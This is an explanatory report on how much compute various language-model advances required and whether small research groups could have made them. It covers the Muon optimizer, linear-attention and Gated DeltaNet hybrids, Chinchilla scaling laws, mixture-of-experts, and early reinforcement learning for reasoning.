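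Moonshot's figure of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' result. Moonshot described its AdamW baselines as strong, but Wen and colleagues cite its report as an example of tuning settings by hand and sharing them between optimizers. They also note that Moonshot tested only the Chinchilla amount of data. However, they extrapolated their own settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones, so part of the decline they found could come from settings that suited Muon less well at that size.

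Hardware can also affect which optimizer performs best. A study by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, found that the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's group seems to have used between one and eight H100s, and its most thoroughly tuned tests had batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Wen's group used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, and the speedrun used about 524,000 when Jordan introduced Muon. A researcher with one GPU and small batches might have tested Muon and reasonably dropped it.

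Muon may also help big developers most when they train with larger batches. Larger batches let more GPUs work on each update, so training finishes sooner, but beyond some size, increasing the batch further helps AdamW little. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. At the normal batch size, Muon matched or beat AdamW on tests of the finished models. Muon's results kept improving as the batches grew, while AdamW's did not.

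These results are evidence against the idea that Muon's benefit disappears just above 1.2 billion parameters. But they compare test scores, which don't convert directly into a compute-equivalent gain, so they can't confirm Moonshot's figure of 1.9. Each run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Most of the evidence is consistent with a compute-equivalent gain slightly above 1, and a larger saving in time for developers that use very large batches.

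### Who could have afforded each step

The table gives the approximate compute for one run at each stage. The first two figures are based on training time on eight H100s at 40% utilisation, and the others on six FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Run | Who trained it | FLOP | Compared with the compute-poor line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speedrun record with Muon | Jordan's group | 5 × 10^18 | 1/2,000 |
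| 1.5-billion-parameter test | Jordan's group | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1/90 |
| Weight-decay test | Moonshot | 4.8 × 10^20 | 1/20 |
| Largest optimizer comparison | Wen and colleagues | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1/7 |
| Moonlight | Moonshot | 10^23 | 10 times |

Jordan's group hasn't published how much compute its experiments used in total. One member, Yuchen Jin, supplied most of the H100 time and ran the tests on larger models. The compute-poor limit would allow more than 80 runs like the 1.5-billion-parameter test, so the discovery of Muon almost certainly falls within it.

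A group with little compute could not have validated Muon at scale, but it could have made some of the repairs. Moonshot's weight-decay test would have taken about two days on one server. The speedrun's second track, which trains a 350-million-parameter model, added weight decay on 8 February 2025, the same month as Moonshot's report. The contest was much less likely to reveal the problem with attention scores, because since October 2024 its models had used QK-norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard length and so limits how large a score can get. Finding that problem took long training runs on a large model without QK-norm, which only a company could afford.

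## Linear-time sequence layers: adopted by some developers, dropped by others

Linear-time sequence layers replace a transformer's KV cache, which stores a key and a value for every token read, with a memory of fixed size. They do the same amount of work for each token, so their total computation grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas attention's grows with the square of the length, even with FlashAttention.

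*MiniMax-01* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a model that mixes both kinds of layer and shows how much memory this can save. Each linear layer has 64 heads, each with a 128 × 128 memory, for a total of about a million numbers. Each attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, so its cache reaches the same size after only 512 tokens. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2,000 times larger than the linear layer's memory.

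Like Muon, these layers change what a model learns, so somebody has to test them in large models. Developers who have tested them disagree about the results.

### Writing to a fixed memory

Without softmax, attention's output for token t is the sum of v_i(k_i · q_t) over all tokens i up to t. The query is the same in every term, so the layer can add up the products v_i k_iᵀ in one matrix S and multiply by the query afterwards. This gives the linear-attention recurrence:

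S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, with output o_t = S_t q_t

The trouble is that S only accumulates. If two tokens have the same key, a query for that key returns the sum of their values. The delta rule avoids this by first reading what S holds under the new key, and then writing only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t(v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ

The layer computes β_t from the current token. At β_t = 1 the new value fully replaces the old one.

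For example, if the values are single numbers and the keys have two entries, S is a row of two numbers. S starts as (0, 7), so it holds 7 under the key (0, 1). Two tokens then arrive with the same key, (1, 0), and the values 10 and 30. Under the delta rule with β = 1, the first token changes S to (10, 7). For the second, the layer reads 10 and adds the difference of 20, which changes S to (30, 7), so the 30 replaces the 10 and the 7 stays the same.

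Another approach multiplies the whole memory by a factor α_t, between 0 and 1, before each write. The table shows S after both tokens, with α = 0.5 for the second token in the rows that use it.

| Rule | Update | Final S |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ | (40, 7) |
| Mamba-2 | αS + vkᵀ | (35, 3.5) |
| DeltaNet | S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | (30, 7) |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | (30, 3.5) |

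Gated DeltaNet combines shrinking with the delta rule. Shrinking affects every stored value equally, so it can clear the memory quickly when the subject changes, but it can't correct one value without changing the rest. The delta rule can make that correction because it changes one association at a time, which also makes it slow to clear the memory.

### From linear attention to Gated DeltaNet

Most of the ideas came from universities and research institutes.

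| Method | Year | Main institutions | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 2020 | Idiap and EPFL, Switzerland | A transformer that runs as a recurrence |
| S4 | 2021 | Stanford | A recurrence designed for very long sequences |
| DeltaNet | 2021 | IDSIA, Switzerland | The delta rule |
| Mamba | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon and Princeton | Updates that depend on the current token |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2024 | MIT and Nvidia | The delta rule with forgetting |

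S4, which came from control theory, has a similar design. It updates a state h with h_t = Ah_{t−1} + Bx_t and outputs Ch_t, where the matrices A, B and C are the same for every token. In Mamba, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, made the update depend on the token, so that a model could keep important words and ignore others. Their 2024 follow-up, Mamba-2, reduced A, which controls how much of the old state is kept, to one number per head. This made Mamba-2 a form of linear attention with decay.

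DeltaNet received little attention for three years because it was slow to train, according to *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024). Its recurrence handles tokens one after another, whereas GPUs are fastest at large matrix multiplications. In 2024 Songlin Yang of MIT and her collaborators found a way to split the text into chunks, process each chunk with matrix multiplications, and pass only S from one chunk to the next. *Gated Delta Networks* extended that algorithm. Yang did the later work as an intern at Nvidia, where her two co-authors worked, so it was partly a company project.

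The discovery experiments were small. Yang and colleagues tested retrieval with models of 1.3 billion parameters. A compute budget at the compute-poor line would be enough to train three such models on more than 400 billion tokens each. The total compute used for the earlier papers is harder to establish.

In these tests, each model had to find one item hidden in a long text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

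| Model | Pass key, 8K tokens | Number, 4K tokens | Long random identifier, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 98.8 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

Gated DeltaNet did best overall, but it still failed to reproduce the identifier almost three-quarters of the time, and its score on the number test fell to 29.6% at 8K tokens. All these layers are known to recall exact details poorly. A memory with keys of length 128 can hold at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys, and beyond that the stored values interfere with one another. Attention avoids this interference by keeping a separate key and value for every earlier token.

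For ordinary text prediction, the gap is smaller. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) replaced only the attention block in a small Llama 2 model and found that Mamba-2's loss was much lower than plain linear attention's and much closer to softmax attention's.

### Hybrid models

Developers deal with the recall problem by keeping some attention layers, which can look up any earlier token. The linear layers do most of the processing with less compute.

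| Model | Date | Total parameters | Linear layer | Linear to attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | Lightning attention | 7 to 1 |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 20 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 to 24 |
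| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also combine Mamba-2 layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

Some of the advertised gains are weak evidence about the layers. Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company develops Qwen, reports that Qwen3-Next matched the older Qwen3-32B with less than 10% of its GPU hours. But Qwen3-Next is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, compared with Qwen3-32B's 32 billion, and it trained on 15 trillion of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek, who?*. Those two differences alone would cut the training FLOP to about 4% of Qwen3-32B's. Alibaba Cloud also claims more than ten times the throughput on texts longer than 32,000 tokens, but having fewer active parameters must explain part of that too.

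Moonshot ran a fairer test in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), training a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated. It also needed up to 75% less KV cache, because about three-quarters of its layers don't have one, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Its linear layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), is Gated DeltaNet with a separate α for each entry of the key, which gives finer control over forgetting. Yang co-wrote the paper.

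Qwen's researchers published a similar comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). They trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on 480 billion tokens. One used attention in every layer. The others kept it in every fourth layer and filled the rest with either Gated DeltaNet or sliding-window attention, which sees only the latest 128 tokens. Average scores over nine benchmarks were 49.9% for full attention, 51.2% for the sliding-window hybrid and 53.8% for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except one of the two coding tests. These results show that it is good at knowledge and reasoning, but none of the benchmarks tests recall from long texts, which is its main suspected weakness.

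Both companies then committed to the design. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) notes that Qwen has used the Gated DeltaNet hybrid from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that Kimi K3 is essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another Chinese developer, also uses KDA. Kimi (2026) reports that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, but that figure covers every change to the architecture, data and training recipe, so KDA's share could be small. Kimi also acknowledges that K3 trails the best proprietary models, whose developers don't disclose what kind of attention they use.

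### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax was the first company to build a very large model around linear attention, and was also the first to drop it. That model, MiniMax-Text-01, used lightning attention, a fast implementation that MiniMax's own staff had devised. But the company's next main model, M2, uses full attention in all 62 layers.

*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, an October 2025 post by Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gives the reasons. According to the post, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time and in small-scale experiments. At a larger scale, it had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, where a model must combine several pieces of information in sequence. The team devised tests for this weakness that needed less compute and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether those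 tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Harder tasks also require far more compute to show a statistically significant difference between two architectures.

Sun's other reasons concerned engineering. Linear attention should in theory take less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but many implementations are limited by memory bandwidth. It is also more sensitive to low numerical precision, which MiniMax had discovered only during reinforcement learning on an earlier model. Finally, it complicates prefix caching, which lets a service reuse its work on the beginning of a conversation. With full attention, a service can keep the keys and values up to any token and discard the rest, but a linear layer blends all the tokens into one matrix, so the service can resume only from points where it saved a copy of that matrix.

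MiniMax has published no scores for the multi-hop deficit. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats the claim that there is a deficit, but its figures compare full attention with a sliding-window hybrid.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
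| Fixing software bugs, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |

The damage appears mainly on long texts, which fits Sun's argument that standard benchmarks can miss it. But MiniMax made these hybrids by converting a model already trained with full attention, and Sun himself thinks later training can hardly change the retrieval patterns such a model has formed. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding-window hybrids could match or beat full attention if each head had a learned way to attend to nothing.

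MiniMax's experience with lightning attention may not apply to newer layers. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives formulas showing that lightning attention shrinks its memory by a fixed factor for each head, whatever the text contains. Lightning attention also has no delta rule. In MiniMax-Text-01, only one layer in eight was an attention layer, compared with roughly one in four in the Qwen and Kimi models. Any of these differences could explain why Moonshot, within a week of Sun's post, reported the opposite result, but no public experiment has tested them separately at that scale. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), a researcher whose team builds hybrids, objected to the popular conclusion that efficient attention was dead. Sun had also called the engineering problems solvable in the post.

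Prefix caching proved workable for Kimi K3, though vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, describes it as the hardest part of supporting the model. Moonshot contributed code for it, and Kimi reports that its service now reuses cached work for more than 90% of input in coding.

MiniMax changed course again in 2026, moving to sparse attention rather than back to linear attention. Its M3 model keeps every key and value but reads only some of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small scoring network that picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query. Ordinary softmax attention then runs on those 2,048 tokens. In a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, this matched full attention on benchmarks and cut attention's arithmetic by a factor of 28.4 at a context length of a million tokens. The cache still grows with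 the text, but exact details stay available, and the method can reuse most existing software.

Developers have since combined the two approaches. The Qwen team replaced the remaining full-attention layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with sparse ones late in pre-training. According to Raschka, Moonshot did the same to the 24 attention layers of K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Each query in those layers also attends to at most 2,048 tokens.

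### What the large runs decided

Years of mostly academic work gave developers a set of layers that trained quickly and had known faults. Tests at 1.3 billion parameters had already found the weakness in recall, which plausibly caused MiniMax's trouble with multi-hop reasoning, though this is unproven. Such tests could not determine how much the weakness would matter in a large hybrid model that kept some attention layers, because small models fail hard reasoning tasks with any kind of attention.

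The runs that informed the decision took more compute than most universities have, though in some cases only slightly more. Each of Qwen's three comparison models took about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so a group with little compute could have trained one of them but not a second to compare it with. Moonshot's comparison runs used 1.4 trillion tokens, according to SGLang's *Kimi Linear*, or about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP each. M2 itself took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and MiniMax chose full attention for it because the company had already drawn a wrong conclusion once from experiments that used less compute.

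Academics have continued to work on the layers since companies adopted them. *Complex KDA* (2026) aims to make Moonshot's layer more expressive. Most of its funding came from public bodies and foundations, and its authors had access to European supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany and Leonardo in Italy.

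## Scaling laws and mixture-of-experts: results that needed industrial compute

Academic groups did most of the early work on linear-time layers, and companies tested them in large hybrid models. For scaling laws and mixture-of-experts, companies also ran the discovery experiments. A scaling law predicts how a model's loss falls as its size, training data and compute grow. Mixture-of-experts is a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. Barnett estimates that the main papers on each used more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times the compute-poor line. Later studies suggest that some of this work could have used less compute.

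### Dividing a budget between size and data

A developer with a compute budget C must choose how many parameters, N, to train on how many tokens, D. Because C is about 6ND, doubling either N or D means halving the other. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to learn all it could from the data, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper from DeepMind, modelled the final loss as

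L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by having limited parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. The constants come from fitting the formula to training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the original fit and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

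Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best model size is

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The first factor is about 0.12 and the exponent on C/6 is 0.513. For a budget of 10^22 FLOP, the best model has about 9 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute to train on 185 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The table compares this split with two others that use the same compute.

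| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 833 billion | 0.281 | 0.091 | 2.189 |
| 9 billion | 185 billion | 0.166 | 0.158 | 2.141 |
| 40 billion | 42 billion | 0.099 | 0.272 | 2.188 |

By the same formula, a run with the right split could reach a loss of 2.19 with less than half the compute, even though the difference in loss is only 0.05. The right split therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.1 over either of the others. If developers always missed the best size by the same factor, this gain would be scale-invariant. A rule with the wrong exponent wastes more compute as budgets grow, because the models get further from the best size.

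### Two answers to the same question

The first widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and data had the wrong exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), nearly all of them at OpenAI, concluded that it was most efficient to train very large models on a modest amount of data. In their law, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers put most of their extra compute into size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

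Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. Train each size of model for four different lengths of time, and find which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
2. Fix nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, train models of several sizes on each budget, and fit a parabola to find the best size.
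3. Fit the loss formula to all the runs at once.

The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

To test this, the group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as had been used to train Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and 65.1% on BIG-bench, a broader collection of tasks, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

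Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in other ways. It trained with AdamW instead of the older Adam, kept a more precise copy of its weights, and used a slightly different tokenizer and mix of data. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the first two changes alone clearly lowered the loss, so the new split explains only part of Chinchilla's lead. The split still mattered a great deal, since according to the corrected formula, a model of the best size could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

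Barnett puts the compute for the Chinchilla scaling laws at 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP. His figure must exclude the training of Chinchilla itself, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The discovery experiments used about ten times the compute-poor line, and the validation run, Chinchilla, used nearly sixty times that line. The experiments were worthwhile for a company because halving the compute of one Gopher-sized run would save more than twice what they used.

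The gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's has grown with the size of training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the change was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times as much at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gets 3.7 times by extrapolating to 2023 compute levels. Both estimates assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule, which is roughly true of GPT-3 and PaLM but uncertain for many other models.

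### Why the experiments covered so many sizes

The exponent is the slope of a line through the best model sizes at different budgets, and that slope is unreliable when the budgets are close together. If a group misjudged the best size by 20% at each end of its range, in opposite directions, the exponent could be wrong by 0.16 with budgets spanning a factor of ten, but by only 0.06 with budgets spanning a factor of 500, as DeepMind's did. Gopher's budget was 190 times the largest of DeepMind's nine. Extrapolating that far with an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 would make a model more than three times too large.

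Very small models also behave differently from larger ones. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results, the lines gave different predictions. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

A group with little compute couldn't have repeated all of the experiments. Fitting a parabola takes at least three training runs, and three runs at 3 × 10^21 FLOP would use nine-tenths of the compute-poor budget.

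### Cheap repairs to both results

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's group had erred by using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. In 2024, two much smaller projects found that other causes contributed more to the error.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to Kaplan's group having left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings make up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters but only about 5% of one with a billion. Pearce, at Microsoft Research, and Song, at MIT, took the Chinchilla formula, counted parameters in Kaplan's way and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used. This gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They confirmed the effect by training five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Training all five once takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, or ten seconds on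 eight H100s at 40% utilisation.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this more thoroughly, with over 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The researchers were from Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and LAION in Germany. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one part of the method at a time. The exponents below are for one of their two datasets.

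| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the optimizer and batch size for each model size | 0.50 |

The first figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's own unadjusted fit gave 0.88, and a correction for batch size brought it down.

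Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. In Kaplan's set-up it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, less than a tenth of that warmup. Small models therefore needed far more data than they should have, and the best model size seemed to rise too steeply with the compute budget.

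Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind had suggested as the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives a similar explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to extrapolating from the early part of training.

DeepMind's paper also contained a mistake. Its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the first two implied about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, didn't have the original data, so they extracted 240 points from a plot in the paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. Their new fit gave an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the main cause of the error was their fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them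 up. The new fit removed the disagreement between the three methods, and it took almost no compute because it only involved fitting five constants to 240 points.

### Could a small group have found it first?

Porian's results suggest that the original sweep didn't have to be so large. The last experiment in the table used 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, about a 65th of the compute-poor line, plus 2.04 × 10^20 for tuning. No model in the fit used more than 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Chinchilla's budget was 23,000 times that, yet the best model size the fitted law predicted for it was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

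But Porian and colleagues knew what answer to expect. They tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla had made standard. They acknowledge that this could favour the Chinchilla result, though their checks suggest the effect was small. A small group that had corrected the parameter count in 2021 and got 0.71 would have had little reason to keep looking for mistakes, since Kaplan had published almost the same number.

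Such mistakes do less harm in larger models. The output layer becomes a tiny part of the total, a fixed warmup becomes short compared with the run, and the optimizer settings matter less. DeepMind could therefore get approximately the right exponent without knowing what was wrong with Kaplan's. More careful work could have replaced much of DeepMind's compute, but only if researchers had known which details needed attention.

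The final test is harder to replace with smaller runs. Hoffmann and colleagues did compare their law with Kaplan's at 10^21 FLOP, and the model sized by their law, with 2.80 billion parameters, beat the one sized by Kaplan's, with 4.74 billion. Together the two runs used a fifth of the compute-poor limit. The result was evidence against Kaplan's law, but a company about to use several hundred times as much compute on one model would reasonably have wanted a test at full size.

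### Scaling laws since Chinchilla

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original Chinchilla analysis in various ways and found that its guidance remained sound. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different loss formula, which predicts the loss of other runs more accurately than Chinchilla's in most of the paper's tests.

Developers still run their own scaling experiments, partly because the best ratio of training tokens to parameters seems to depend on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Barnett estimates that Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers also deliberately train many smaller models on more tokens than the ratio recommends, because small models are cheaper to serve to users. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version was trained on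 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

The largest models in a family still tend to be near the compute-optimal split between model size and training data, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper, from the Open Athena AI Foundation and the University of Michigan, identifies a bias in the second of DeepMind's methods for estimating that split. Meta had used this method for Llama 3. It fits a parabola to loss against model size, but the true curve isn't a parabola. If one side of the true curve is steeper than the other, or the tested sizes aren't centred on the best one, the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place.

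Czech and colleagues extracted Meta's data from its published plot, much as Epoch AI had done with DeepMind's. For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula. They estimated that using the higher count would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 250 times the compute-poor line. Nobody has tested this estimate by training a second model of that size with the other split, and the two methods nearly agreed once badly placed data points were removed. Still, a small group used a published plot and better statistics to find a possible saving far larger than its own compute budget.

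### How mixture-of-experts works

In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Mixture-of-experts breaks this link, so a model can have more parameters without needing more compute per token. In an ordinary transformer layer, a feed-forward block of large matrices processes each token after attention. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them:

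1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix to get a score for each expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights.
2. The router picks the k experts with the largest weights.
3. Only those experts process the token. The layer multiplies each one's output by its weight and adds up the results.

With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k = 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two experts are not run. Some designs rescale the chosen weights to sum to one.

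Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters that every token uses and another 15 billion divided among 64 experts, 8 of which process each token. Only about 2.9 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active for each token, so training it takes about 18% of the arithmetic of a dense model (one without experts) of the same total size. It saves no memory, because the GPUs must hold all 16 billion.

The main difficulty is load balancing. An expert that gets more tokens early learns faster, so the router sends it even more, and other experts may hardly learn. Imbalance also wastes hardware, since different GPUs usually hold different experts. If eight GPUs hold one expert each and share 8,000 tokens evenly, each processes 1,000. If one expert gets 3,000, its GPU takes three times as long while the others wait for it to finish.

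The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the router sends too many tokens to the same experts. The penalty keeps the GPUs busy, but it can push a token towards a less suitable expert. DeepSeek later avoided this by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. Training lowers the number for an overloaded expert and raises it for an underused one. The number affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

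### From Google's experts to DeepSeek's

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google put large mixture-of-experts layers into LSTMs in 2017, shortly before he and other Google researchers introduced the transformer. Google's Switch Transformer of 2021 simplified routing by using one expert per token, and grew to more than a trillion parameters. DeepSeek's 2024 design, DeepSeekMoE, used many smaller experts and added a few that process every token. With smaller experts, the router can choose among more combinations for the same amount of arithmetic. There are 120 ways to choose 2 experts from 16, but if each expert is split into four, there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 from 64.

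Barnett estimates that DeepSeekMoE took 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP, about twelve times the compute-poor line. His catalogue includes neither Google paper, so this figure covers a late refinement, not the original idea. It includes both the models trained to choose the design and those trained to demonstrate it at a useful size. Barnett notes that his figures aren't lower bounds on the compute an innovation requires, since researchers could probably have used less.

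It is less clear how the gain from adding experts changes with scale than it is for Chinchilla's gain. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a 2022 study by Clark and others found that adding experts helped less as models got larger. But they note that Clark's group trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's had, which may have made experts look less useful than they are. Under the loss formula, a fixed amount of data limits how much extra parameters can help. For the model in the earlier example, with 40 billion parameters and 42 billion tokens, even unlimited extra parameters could lower the loss by only 0.099.

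*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts. It takes this figure from earlier literature because the MIT-led group found the design hard to evaluate properly in its own experiments, whose transformers had at most 29 million parameters. Developers' choices suggest that the gain doesn't disappear in large models. Llama 3 was dense, but DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters, both use mixture-of-experts.

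A small group could do some of this work. Training a model with 1 billion active parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so about 80 such runs would fit under the compute-poor line, enough to compare many routing rules. Barnett estimates that the experiments for DeepSeek's method of balancing load across experts without a penalty used 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the line, though a company ran them.

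Memory and networking are bigger obstacles. At 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills 5.6 terabytes, while eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes. A group with one server can test whether a router balances its experts in a small model, but it can't measure how much time hundreds of GPUs would lose waiting for one another, which could cancel the saving in arithmetic.

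## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: cheap ideas and expensive runs

Reinforcement learning for reasoning comes after pre-training, the stage that scaling laws and mixture-of-experts mostly concern. A model attempts problems that a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Small experiments were enough to develop the basic ideas, but turning them into leading models and finding out which details matter in long runs took far more compute than a small group has.

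### How the training works

The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With automatic checking, one round works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same question from the current model.
2. Check each answer, by comparing its final line with the known solution or by running its code on test cases. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
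3. Give each answer an advantage, A = (r − mean)/std, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.
4. Raise the probability of every token in the answers with positive advantages, and lower it in the others.

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

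| Correct answers out of four | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | No signal | No signal |

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model, and it includes a KL penalty, as RLHF does. It differs from PPO in step 3, where it compares each answer with the group's average instead of a trained network's prediction. As Lambert notes, this saves the memory that an extra set of weights would take up. Checking answers automatically also removes the need for a reward model.

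### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already used most of this loop in *STaR*. They had a model write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. When it got one wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. All four researchers were at Stanford, and one also worked at Google.

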